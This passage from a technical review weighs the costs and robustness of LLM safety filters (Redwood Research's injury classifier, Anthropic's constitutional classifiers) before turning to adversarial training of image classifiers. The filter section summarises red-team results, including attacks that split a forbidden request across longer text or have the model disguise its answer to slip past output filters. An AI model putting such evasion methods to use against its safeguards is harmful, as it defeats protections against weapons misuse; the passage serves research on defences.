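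A false alarm rate of that size is worse here than in Redwood Research's project, because the story generator could try again without the user noticing, while a chat filter that stops an answer leaves the user with nothing. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a more practical version with more permitted topics, new thresholds and smaller models. It covered only chemical weapons. It blocked more than 95% of automated attacks of types not used in its training, compared with 14% for the model without filters. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones, and the filters increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

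The breadth of the forbidden topics seems to affect the rate of false alarms. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, it wrongly flagged about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. That is far below 44%, but more than four times the increase in refusals from the filter for chemical weapons alone.

### False alarms when harmful requests are rare

An increase of 0.38 points sounds small, but harmful requests are probably much rarer still. Let b be the share of requests that are harmful, f the false alarm rate and m the miss rate. Then

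harmless requests blocked per harmful request blocked = (1 − b)·f / ( b·(1 − m) )

Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful and the filter's false alarm rate is 0.4%. For every 10,000 requests, the filter wrongly blocks about 40 harmless ones. Even if it catches every harmful request, only about one in 41 blocked requests is harmful, and only a lower false alarm rate can improve that ratio.

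If one request in a million is harmful, the same filter blocks about 4,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. Injuries were much more common in Redwood Research's test, at 2.4%. The original filter therefore rejected only about 10 harmless snippets for each injurious one, even though its false alarm rate was 25.5%.

Blocking at 40 to 1 is worthwhile overall if letting one harmful request through is more than 40 times as bad as refusing one harmless request. Almost everyone would accept that for requests for help with a weapon of mass destruction, but hardly anyone would for requests for mild insults. Who is blocked also matters, because a user who urgently needed an answer may suffer much more than the average blocked user.

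### Whether rejected answers can be replaced

Rejection is an efficient way to improve reliability only if there are many acceptable answers, a rejection does little harm, and the threshold still works under attack. Stories meet the first condition unusually well, since a scene can continue in countless ways without an injury. Even so, the last of Redwood Research's filters rejected all 100 proposed sentences for 13 of the 5,000 test prompts, so the system returned nothing for those prompts.

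Thirteen in 5,000 is a small loss, but other tasks have fewer acceptable answers. If a question has one correct answer and the filter rejects it, a hundred more attempts will produce the same answer or wrong ones. Asked in his conversation with Filan about tasks that require steering towards a narrow goal, as in the board game Go, Ziegler guessed that such strict thresholds would noticeably reduce performance.

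The quality test was also easy because people judged only one added sentence at a time. Ziegler expected that a whole story written under the filter would eventually become rather boring. A war story, for example, loses very little when one sentence avoids injuries, but it may be ruined if a hundred sentences in a row do.

### Who pays for a rejection

Rejecting more inputs harms people whose legitimate work resembles the forbidden kind. Sharma and colleagues collected 1,000 chemistry-related requests from real users of chat models. The model itself refused 3.6% of them, and the filters blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase in refusals for ordinary traffic. If each question carries the same independent risk, a chemist who asks 20 such questions a day has roughly an even chance of being blocked by the filters at least once that day.

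The filters wrongly flagged difficult questions more often. They flagged 26.05% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 1.50% of the easier chemistry questions in another test. This barely affects the average over all traffic because few users ask such questions, but the model may be most valuable to those users.

Some false alarms may come from the filters' limited knowledge of chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found that, at the same level of robustness, larger filter models generally raised fewer false alarms on technical questions. A developer can therefore avoid some false alarms by using a larger filter, which takes more compute. However, some harmless and harmful requests are for exactly the same information, and no filter can distinguish them by text alone.

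### Whether the threshold holds under attack

Lowering the threshold helps against ordinary harmful items because most of them score high. It helps less against an attacker, who chooses items that score low. Redwood Research could have caught the garden scene, which scored 0.0010, by lowering the threshold from 0.0018 to 0.0009. But that would have rejected even more harmless sentences, and an attacker could have replaced a few more words to get below the new threshold.

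Attackers also got past Anthropic's filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further attacks on a system that, like the one of 2025, had separate filters for messages and answers. An attack method counted as a serious vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Attackers found 13 such methods in about 695,000 attempts. Four of the methods worked on all eight questions, and the people who found those four reported working an average of 27 hours.

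Some attacks hid pieces of a request within a longer text and had the model reassemble them. Others made the model disguise its answer so that the filter that checked only the answer would miss it. Because the filters could not detect dangerous content in these forms, neither kind of attack had to find a gap just below the threshold.

Such attacks also made the model's answers less useful to the attacker. Its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. This difference is a bad sign because it suggests that attackers can find methods that damage the answers less.

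Anthropic's solution was to have a single filter read the answer together with the message that prompted it, which makes a disguise easier to see through. Serious vulnerabilities per attempt fell by about half. This improvement did not come from a stricter threshold, because the researchers set both the old and the new system to refuse 0.1% of conversations in a public collection. But a larger filter had to read every answer, which made the system 50% more expensive.

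Two further changes reduced the computation needed. In a two-stage system, a small filter checks every conversation and passes about 10% of them to a larger filter. The small filter doesn't block conversations itself, so it can raise many false alarms without affecting users. In the newest version, a linear probe replaces the small filter. The probe is a simple formula that calculates a score from numbers the chat model already computes while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger filter, and the system then combined the two scores.

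| System | Computing cost, relative to separate filters | Serious vulnerabilities / attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for message and answer | 100% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One filter for both | 150% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then large filter | 27.8% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large filter | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% in the table is a share of the older filters' compute, not the chat model's. If the older filters added about as much to the chat model's compute as the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the newest ones add less than 1%. Some of the reduction came from newer models and more efficient software rather than from the two-stage design.

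Cunningham and colleagues compare the newest system's refusal rate of 0.05%, measured on a month of real traffic, with the 2025 figure of 0.38%. But their version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of that improvement doesn't come from the new design. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a refusal rate of 0.05% still means blocking about four harmless requests for each harmful one, compared with nearly 40 at 0.38%.

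On these figures, defenders improved robustness, refusals and compute use together, which is the strongest evidence for the fourth view. The evidence about attacks is weaker because the last three rows of the table are based on one to five vulnerabilities each, too few to rank those systems reliably, and because the rewards and questions changed between some of the tests.

One group of attackers can also miss what another group would find. In about 1,700 hours of attacks on the newest system, no participant found a method that worked on all eight questions. Participants had found none for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the reward programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

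## How much accuracy robust image classifiers lose and what reduces the loss

An image classifier can't avoid mistakes by rejecting inputs, as a filter can, so making it robust lowers its standard accuracy. In July 2026, Bunzel calculated this loss for 186 robust classifiers from RobustBench. RobustBench lists each network's standard and robust accuracy, but the size of the loss also depends on the accuracy of a comparable network after ordinary training, which RobustBench doesn't list.

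### Which ordinary network to compare with

Bunzel subtracted the standard accuracy of each robust network from that of several ordinary ones. The table shows the average loss in percentage points. (CIFAR-100 has photographs of the same size as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.)

| Dataset and attacker's limit | Robust networks | Loss against the best ordinary network | Loss against the same or a similar design | Loss against exactly the same design |
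|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels per pixel | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels per pixel | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 networks) |
| ImageNet, 4 levels per pixel | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 networks) |

A company choosing a classifier wants to know how much accuracy it gives up by using a robust one instead of the most accurate one available. But many robust networks use older or weaker designs, which would be less accurate after any kind of training. Resolving the dispute about what causes the accuracy loss therefore requires comparing networks of the same design, which comes closer to isolating the effect of robust training.

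About half of the design matches are approximate, because nobody has published an ordinary accuracy for the exact design. Many robust networks are WideResNets, a family of image networks whose names give their depth and width. Bunzel, for example, compares the large WideResNet-70-16 with the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has an ordinary accuracy of 95.34% on CIFAR-10.

This substitution seems to have introduced a CIFAR-10 accuracy into the CIFAR-100 results. The most robust CIFAR-100 network has a standard accuracy of 75.13%, which Bunzel reports as 20.21 points below its match. The match would then have an accuracy of 95.34%, exactly the figure for CIFAR-10, while the related WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The largest CIFAR-100 loss, 34.48 points, fits the same error, since RobustBench lists a WideResNet-70-16 with a standard accuracy of 60.86%, and the two numbers also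 add up to 95.34%. The average loss of 17.5 points is therefore probably too high. The average of 14.0 points from exact matches is more trustworthy, although it comes from only ten networks.

The measured loss depends on which ordinary network is the baseline, even when it has the same design as the robust one. Bunzel uses 96.0% as the accuracy of an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, but the one on RobustBench reaches 94.78%. A robust network of that design with a standard accuracy of 92.44% has therefore lost either 3.6 or 2.3 points. For ImageNet, Bunzel uses ordinary networks trained with an original recipe rather than a later, improved one, which makes the loss look smaller. One robust network is even 0.39 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

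The best ordinary networks may also have had far more training data. Bunzel tried to exclude networks trained on extra data, but the best accuracy stayed the same on all three datasets. On ImageNet it is 91.0%, which is the accuracy of CoCa, a model trained on a huge collection of captioned images, so the filter probably missed some models. Some of the figure captions are also wrong. One gives 64% as the upper limit on the standard accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 networks, but the tables give an average of 87.49%, which agrees with RobustBench.

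The averages don't show how much accuracy is lost to reach any particular level of robustness. The 98 CIFAR-10 networks include four whose defences failed under AutoAttack, which left them with robust accuracies below 2%. Those four have standard accuracies of only 89% to 94%, so they lost standard accuracy and gained almost no robustness.

### The current records

All of these accuracy losses come with only partial robustness. Bunzel's most robust CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 75.28%. It is the best network by Bartoldson and colleagues with an added component, MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals.

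RobustBench now gives this network a robust accuracy of only 73.10%. AutoAttack relies on the gradient, which measures how a small change to a pixel affects the output, and MeanSparse makes the gradient hard to calculate. A stronger attack calculates it by replacing the step that causes the difficulty with a smooth approximation. The original network scores 73.71% without MeanSparse, so MeanSparse lowered robust accuracy by 0.6 points, although it had seemed to raise it by 1.6. The same reversal occurred with another CIFAR-10 network and with one on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking.

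The original network by Bartoldson and colleagues therefore ranks first again on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the leading network has a standard accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

Some networks outside the ranking have higher reported accuracy. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a standard accuracy of 95.76% and a robust accuracy of 74.97% on CIFAR-10, and 82.45% and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. The networks are transformers that divide an image into small patches and learn which patches to combine. The researchers measured these figures themselves with AutoAttack, and RobustBench did not list the networks as of April 2026. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a robust accuracy of 71.0% for a network with a billion parameters trained on about a billion images,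 compared with 62.12% for the best ImageNet network in Bunzel's data.

An attacker can still fool the best CIFAR-10 networks on about one photograph in four, and the best CIFAR-100 networks on more than half. Nobody knows how much standard accuracy a network would lose if it failed on only one attacked photograph in a thousand, because no such network exists for these datasets.

Networks with mathematical guarantees of robustness can lose much more accuracy. One of the CIFAR-10 networks provably withstands every allowed change on 32.24% of the test images. Its standard accuracy is 44.73%, almost 55 points below that of the best ordinary network.

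### TRADES and the weight on robustness

The simplest way to reduce the loss of standard accuracy is to give robustness less weight during training. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, write several training methods as versions of one formula:

training loss = ordinary loss + β · (loss under attack − ordinary loss)

Setting β = 0 gives ordinary training, and β = 1 gives the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. Setting β = ½ gives ordinary and attacked images equal weight. Tsipras and colleagues used this equal mixture and recovered some standard accuracy but lost some robustness.

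TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the difference in brackets with a measure of how much the attack changes the network's answer:

TRADES loss = E [ L(x, y; θ) + β · max over δ in Δ of KL( q(x) ‖ q(x + δ) ) ]

Here q(x) is the list of class probabilities the network gives for image x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as before. The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary images, and the second rewards answers that change little under attack. The second term doesn't contain the label y, so a wrong answer adds nothing to it if the attack leaves the probabilities unchanged.

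Suppose an image belongs to one of two classes, and network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 without an attack and 0.7 with one. Its ordinary loss is 0.105 and its KL term is 0.116. Network B gives the correct class 0.7 without an attack and 0.65 with one, so its ordinary loss is 0.357 and its KL term is 0.006. Network A has the lower total loss when β = 1 (0.22 against 0.36), but network B has the lower total when β = 6 (0.39 against 0.80). A large β therefore favours networks whose output probabilities change little under attack, even if they give the correct class a lower probability on ordinary images.

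For networks of the same design, RobustBench gives a standard accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04% for the method of Mądry and colleagues, and 84.92% and 53.08% for TRADES. TRADES lost about 2 points of standard accuracy and gained 9 points of robust accuracy. (It used a very slightly lower limit on the attack in training.)

A larger β doesn't always buy more robustness. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on CIFAR-10 with five different values:

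| | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 4 | β = 5 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 95.21% | 94.35% | 94.07% | 93.39% | 93.07% |
| Robust accuracy | 71.22% | 71.31% | 71.06% | 70.98% | 70.69% |

Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered standard accuracy by more than 2 points and did not improve robustness. With 10,000 test images, the small differences in robust accuracy could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a β of 5 gave WideResNets their highest robust accuracy, so the best value depends on the network. A developer who copies β from another design may lose accuracy without gaining robustness.

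### Synthetic training images

The largest improvements in recent years came from training on artificial images. Developers make these images with diffusion models, which are trained to remove noise from photographs and can then turn pure noise into a new picture of a requested class. The requested class serves as the label, so developers can make millions of training examples without paying anyone to label them.

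RobustBench has enough entries for one design, the WideResNet-28-10, to show the effect on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Robust self-training with extra photographs (2019) | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 1 million synthetic images (2022) | 88.61% | 61.04% |
| 20 million synthetic images (2023) | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 10 million synthetic images, different training objective (2023) | 93.69% | 63.89% |

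Between 2019 and 2023, the best robust accuracy in the table rose by almost 8 points, and the standard accuracy of the same networks rose by almost 3 points. If the 2019 network had already reached a limit set by the data, no later network could have done better on both measures, so its training must have caused much of its loss of accuracy. The last two rows still show a trade-off, since the network with the higher standard accuracy is less robust. The ordinary network in the first row was also trained without synthetic images, and they might have improved it too.

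Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images among the training images, drawing on a collection of 50 million. They measured robust accuracy with a 40-step PGD attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack. Trained only on the original photographs, their transformer had a standard accuracy of 77.16% and a robust accuracy of 56.85%. With half of the training images synthetic, it reached 93.28% and 71.29%. With 90% synthetic, it reached 94.40% and 73.77%, and it did almost as well with no original photographs.

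This result is strong evidence that limited data and training methods cause much of the loss. The generated images gave the network more varied examples and made individual ones harder to memorise, but they added no new observations of real objects, because the generator had learned from the CIFAR-10 training photographs. However, transformers do unusually badly on small datasets, so a WideResNet would gain less than the transformer's 17 points in standard accuracy.

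Larger networks and longer training also improved both clean and robust accuracy. With the same 50 million synthetic images, a transformer with 85 million parameters reached 94.35% clean and 71.31% robust accuracy after 2,000 passes through the training set, and 94.92% and 72.52% after 6,000. The record figures of 95.76% and 74.97% took 302 million parameters and 10,000 passes. If a pass covers 50,000 images, the reported training speed implies that this run took about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's AI chips, for photographs only 32 pixels wide. Further gains in robust accuracy will take increasing amounts of compute if Bartoldson and colleagues' predicted ceiling near 90% is roughly right.

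### Stopping before robust overfitting

Longer training helped Wu and colleagues because they had so many images. With only the original photographs, training past a certain point often causes robust overfitting, in which the network withstands more attacks on its training images but fewer on new ones.

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces the fall in robust accuracy during training to a minority of difficult images. The researchers ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks got them wrong during training, then tracked the 10,000 hardest and the 10,000 easiest. After 100 passes through the training data, they reduced the size of the parameter updates. From then on, the network learned to withstand attacks on the hard images, and its robust accuracy on test images fell rapidly, while its accuracy on the easy training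 images hardly changed. In ordinary training, the same step caused only a slight drop in test accuracy.

A simple two-class model shows why attacks affect hard images more. The network gives an image a score s, and the probability of the correct class is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Apart from a factor that depends on the size of the input, the image's influence on the parameter updates is one minus that probability. Suppose an easy image has a score of 6, a hard one has a score of 1, and an attack lowers each score by 1. The easy image's influence rises from 0.002 to 0.007, and the hard image's rises from 0.27 to 0.50. Adversarial training thus adds much more to the influence of hard images. Some of these are atypical of their class or have the wrong label, so the network can fit them only by memorising them.

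Developers can limit the loss of accuracy by stopping training early. Wu and colleagues describe a procedure from earlier work in which developers set aside 1,024 training images, attack them with 40-step PGD after every pass through the training data, and keep the version of the network that does best on them. This adds some computation and leaves slightly fewer images for training.

Early stopping can help as much as a new training objective. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) popularised the technique, and RobustBench lists a network from the paper with 85.34% standard accuracy and 53.42% robust accuracy. Both figures are slightly higher than those for TRADES, although the early-stopped network is also twice as wide. Some of the apparent advantage of TRADES over plain adversarial training may therefore come from when developers stopped training.

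Lee and colleagues found that removing hard images from training improved robustness, but a developer doesn't know in advance how many to remove. They propose keeping the hard images and lowering the target probability for the labelled class, which ordinary training pushes towards 1. The harder the image, the more their method lowers its target, which reduces the pressure on the network to memorise it. They report higher robust accuracy in their own tests on several datasets.

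Wu and colleagues used the last version of each network instead of stopping training early. Robustness still improved when they trained for five times as many passes, so their millions of synthetic images seem to have largely prevented robust overfitting.

### Combining a robust and an ordinary classifier

A developer can also combine an accurate but fragile network with a robust one. MixedNUTS, a method that Yatong Bai and colleagues published in 2024, does this without training either network further. Robust classifiers tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. MixedNUTS exaggerates this difference with a simple formula, then takes a weighted average of the two networks' probabilities.

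For example, let the robust network have a weight of 0.6 and the ordinary one 0.4, and consider a photograph of a cat that could also be a dog:

- Without an attack, the robust network is unsure and gives "cat" a probability of 0.45. The ordinary network gives it 0.99. The average is 0.67, so the ordinary network corrects the mistake.
- Under attack, the ordinary network gives "cat" only 0.01. If the robust network is confident and gives it 0.95, the average is 0.57, and the answer is still right.
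- If the robust network gives "cat" only 0.55 under attack, the average is 0.33. The attack succeeds, although it would have failed against the robust network alone.

The method therefore improves standard accuracy but slightly reduces robustness. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists MixedNUTS at 95.19% standard accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy, under an attack that its developers adapted to the mixture. The best single network of the same size as the mixture's robust half reaches 93.27% and 71.07%. The tradeoff is much better on CIFAR-100. According to RobustBench, MixedNUTS reaches 83.08% and 41.80% there, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the leading single network, so it gains almost 8 points of standard accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy.

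These figures show that at least those developers who can run two networks can avoid much of a robust network's accuracy loss at the same level of robustness. Developers still have to choose between standard and robust accuracy, though. An earlier mixture from the same line of work has a standard accuracy of 85.21% on CIFAR-100 but a robust accuracy of only 38.72%.

Mixtures also distort Bunzel's comparison. The smallest accuracy loss against a similar design on CIFAR-10 is 0.11 points, which matches the difference between an earlier mixture (95.23%) and the ordinary WideResNet-40-8 (95.34%). But the mixture itself contains a large ordinary network, so comparing it with that network alone would be fairer.

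### Training methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer research tries to identify which part of adversarial training lowers standard accuracy. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images close to the boundary between two classes, defined as those that an attack can push across the boundary with a tenth of the usual perturbation limit. Weakening the attacks on these images during training hardly changed the network's robustness, and it raised standard accuracy when the attack strength was suitable. Weakening the attacks on all the other images greatly reduced robustness.

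Their training method therefore uses weaker attacks near the boundary. It also trains the network so that its answer to a blend of two attacked versions of a photograph matches the corresponding blend of its answers to the unattacked versions, which should make its answers change more smoothly. They report that the method balanced the two accuracies better than 14 earlier methods in their own tests on three datasets. If others confirm the result about boundary images, it will be direct evidence that standard adversarial training loses some accuracy without gaining any robustness.

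In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues train one copy of a network on ordinary images and another on attacked ones. They average the two copies' parameters and periodically restart both from the average. Each copy can use the settings that suit its own task, while the averaging keeps them similar enough to combine. A third copy addresses a different trade-off, in which training against small changes to every pixel makes a network less robust to attacks that limit the total change. The researchers report improvements on both this trade-off and the one between accuracy and robustness.

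A third method adapts a network pretrained on ImageNet. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, found that 5% of a transformer's parameters accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient during adversarial training, so they update only those parameters. On CIFAR-10, the method beat LoRA, a common technique that trains small added matrices instead of the original parameters, by 3.04 points in standard accuracy and 2.83 points in robust accuracy under a 20-step attack. In their tests on that transformer, it also produced a more robust network than adversarially training all the parameters. The method saves memory but not computation, because it still requires calculating the full gradient.

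Those gains are over a weak baseline. The transformer with fully updated parameters had a standard accuracy of 85.04% and a robust accuracy of 43.60%, while the transformer of similar size that Wu and colleagues trained with synthetic images had a robust accuracy above 71% even under AutoAttack. The gains may shrink or vanish when a developer adds the same methods to the best available training.

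Not all new methods claim to improve both robust and standard accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes a component that strengthens some of a network's internal signals and weakens others. The component raised a small CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy by 4.99 points under a combination of attacks, but standard accuracy fell modestly, which the paper calls a common trade-off.

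In all four cases, the developers measured the gains themselves. RobustBench provides no independent check of these methods because its newest entries date from 2024. The gains should be treated with caution, particularly where a method adds components to the classifier, because MeanSparse scored well against AutoAttack but did not keep that score against an attack designed for MeanSparse.

### The loss that remains

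Bunzel reports that the average standard accuracy of newly published robust networks on CIFAR-10 rose from 84.56% in 2020 to 91.42% in 2024, while the best ordinary network's accuracy stayed at 99.50%. On ImageNet, the robust networks' average rose from 60.25% to 77.35%. The most robust networks are also more accurate than the average robust one. The ten most robust on CIFAR-10 trail the best ordinary network by 5.9 points, about half the average loss for all 98. These trends suggest that better data and training can avoid much of the loss.

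These results don't show that the accuracy loss can fall to zero. Among the 41 CIFAR-10 networks with an exact match, the smallest loss is 2.18 points. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the ten most robust networks trail the best ordinary ones by 21.2 and 13.1 points. These gaps could reflect an unavoidable loss of the kind Tsipras and colleagues describe, or developers may not have found good enough methods yet.

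Wu and colleagues' best robust transformer classifies 95.76% of unattacked photographs correctly, about as many as an ordinary WideResNet-28-10. But it still makes more than eight times as many mistakes on them as the best ordinary network.

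## What adversarial training changes in learned representations

An image classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a simple last layer works out the class from that list. Adversarial training changes the representation, but whether it "distorts" it depends on which of three effects the word refers to, and any of them can happen without the others. The network may lose information it could have used. Its representation may move away from what people see in the picture. Or the training may spread mistakes unevenly, so that accuracy falls much more on some classes than on others.

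### Patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for information that robust training discards. They define a feature as any number f(x) computed from an image, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the class, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change:

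useful: E [ y · f(x) ] > 0

robustly useful: E [ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature meets only the first condition, like the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' invented task. Nobody can list the features of real photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to filter them. They trained a robust network on CIFAR-10 against attacks with a total change of at most 0.5, which is about 2 brightness levels per colour value if the attacker spreads it evenly. They then made a new training set as follows:

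1. Take a training image, such as a cat, and record its representation in the robust network.
2. Pick another training image at random, such as a truck.
3. Alter the truck in 1,000 small steps until its representation is close to the cat's.
4. Add the result to the new training set with the label "cat".

Whatever the robust network ignores still comes from the starting picture, so it carries no information about the label. Ilyas and colleagues made a second set in the same way, using an ordinary network instead of the robust one. The images in this set mostly still look like the starting picture, so many of the labels would look wrong to a person. The researchers then trained new networks on each set without adversarial training and tested them on unmodified CIFAR-10 photographs.

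| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, total change of 0.25 | Robust accuracy, total change of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

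The third network withstood many attacks even though its training included none. Removing information from the images was enough for ordinary training to produce some robustness.

The other experiment isolates the patterns that an attacker can reverse. Ilyas and colleagues attacked each training image, again with a total change of at most 0.5, until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class. They then relabeled the image with that class. They chose the wrong class at random in one version of the experiment and always used the next class on the list in the other. In the second version, every cat was labeled "deer", and every image would look mislabeled to a person.

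A new network trained only on these images classified 43.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, when guessing would give 10%. If it had learned what a cat looks like, it would have called every cat a deer. With random wrong labels, accuracy was 63.3%. On Restricted ImageNet, which sorts photographs into nine broad groups of animals, accuracy was 64.4%, or 87.9% with random wrong labels, for attacks with a total change of up to 3 (again about 2 levels per value).

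The tiny changes made by the attack were the network's only source of information about the correct classes, so those changes must contain patterns that also occur in new photographs. Adversarial training stops a network from relying on such patterns and so discards useful information. Ilyas and colleagues add that this would explain why robust training needs more examples, because each one contains less usable information.

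In the table, robust training loses 4.4 points of accuracy. The 43.7% doesn't measure this loss, because a network can often get the same answer from visible features. The experiment also doesn't prove that losing accuracy is unavoidable. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task with non-robust features for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, although ordinary training doesn't find it.

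### Features or bugs

The experiment could be flawed if the attacks add faint traces of visible features. For example, an attack that turns a cat into a "deer" could make the picture slightly browner, and a network could learn from that. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested this by training a linear classifier on ten features that an attacker provably can't reverse with a total change of 0.25. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on the set with random wrong labels, so some visible information had leaked in. It reached only 6.81% on the set with fixed wrong labels, which is worse than guessing, so the 43.7% is the more trustworthy result.

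The main objection is that many adversarial inputs have nothing to do with useful patterns. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran designed an attack that pushes one network towards a wrong class while keeping the answers of ten similar networks correct. With a limit of 8 brightness levels, it fooled its target 98.6% of the time, but the same images produced the chosen wrong answer in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD attacks. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with fixed wrong labels. A network trained on his images classified only 2.5% of real photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% for PGD images. His attack had exploited weaknesses specific to one network, which taught the new network nothing about photographs.

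He also showed that such bugs can arise when the data have no fragile patterns. He trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. But after the network had memorised 10,000 training images, including the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

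In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that bugs exist and say they never claimed otherwise. They argue that fixing the bugs won't make a network robust as long as it also relies on useful patterns that an attacker can reverse. They also take Nakkiran's result as support for their explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. If attacks transfer because different networks learn the same useful patterns, an attack that doesn't transfer should teach a new network nothing, which is what Nakkiran found.

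The reply answers the objection, but the distinction between bugs and useful patterns still matters, because removing a bug doesn't reduce accuracy, while giving up a useful pattern may. Neither side measured how much of a typical network's vulnerability comes from each. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, from January 2026, still distinguishes adversarial inputs that exploit bugs from those that exploit useful patterns.

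In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later questioned what the hidden patterns are useful for. They trained networks on the filtered images with four methods. One learned from labels, as in the original experiments. The other three learned without labels, by matching different views of the same image, filling in hidden parts or removing noise. For each method, they compared the accuracy of a simple classifier built on the resulting representation with the accuracy the same method reached on the original photographs. With CIFAR-10 images filtered by a robust network, the worst method reached 79% of its usual accuracy. With images filtered by an ordinary network, the worst reached only 31%.

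So the patterns that robust training discards are real, but they may help with little besides predicting labels. Li and colleagues also questioned the robustness of networks trained on the filtered images, and their results show that filtering the data is no substitute for adversarial training. Under AutoAttack with a total change of 0.5, a network had a robust accuracy of about 19%, not far below the original 21.85%. Against changes of 4 brightness levels per pixel, robust accuracy fell to about 12%, and one of the methods without labels gave only 0.23%.

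### Transfer to new tasks

If the discarded patterns help mainly with the original labels, a robust network's representation could still be good for other tasks. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* on 12 image datasets, including aircraft, flowers, food and pets. They took networks trained on ImageNet and trained a new last layer for each dataset, keeping all the other layers fixed.

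Robust networks had higher average accuracy on all 12 tasks, although the differences on flowers, pets and textures were tiny. The average gain was about 5 percentage points, but it was only 2.7 points without CIFAR-10 (which rose from 81.29% to 95.50%) and CIFAR-100 (from 60.08% to 81.16%). When Salman and colleagues retrained the whole network for each task, the average gain over all 12 shrank to about 0.8 points. Robust networks were also a better starting point for finding and outlining objects in photographs.

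The results for one network design, ResNet-50, show that standard accuracy on the original task and accuracy on a new task can move in opposite directions. The transfer figures in this table are for a frozen network with a new last layer.

| Attacker's limit in training, in brightness levels | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 after transfer | CIFAR-100 after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.80% | 78.16% | 55.57% |
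| 0.5 | 73.73% | 90.55% | 72.89% |
| 1 | 72.05% | 91.51% | 74.16% |
| 2 | 69.10% | 92.74% | 76.22% |
| 4 | 63.86% | 93.35% | 77.17% |
| 8 | 54.53% | 93.68% | 76.70% |

Training against the weakest attack gives most of the benefit and lowers ImageNet accuracy by only 2 points. Raising the attack strength from 0.5 to 8 levels lowers ImageNet accuracy by another 19 points and adds about 3 or 4 points on the new tasks.

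Adversarially trained networks transfer well despite their lower accuracy. When Salman and colleagues compared six other designs at the same level of robustness, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on CIFAR-10. Robustness and accuracy both seem to help transfer, but training against stronger attacks increases robustness and reduces accuracy.

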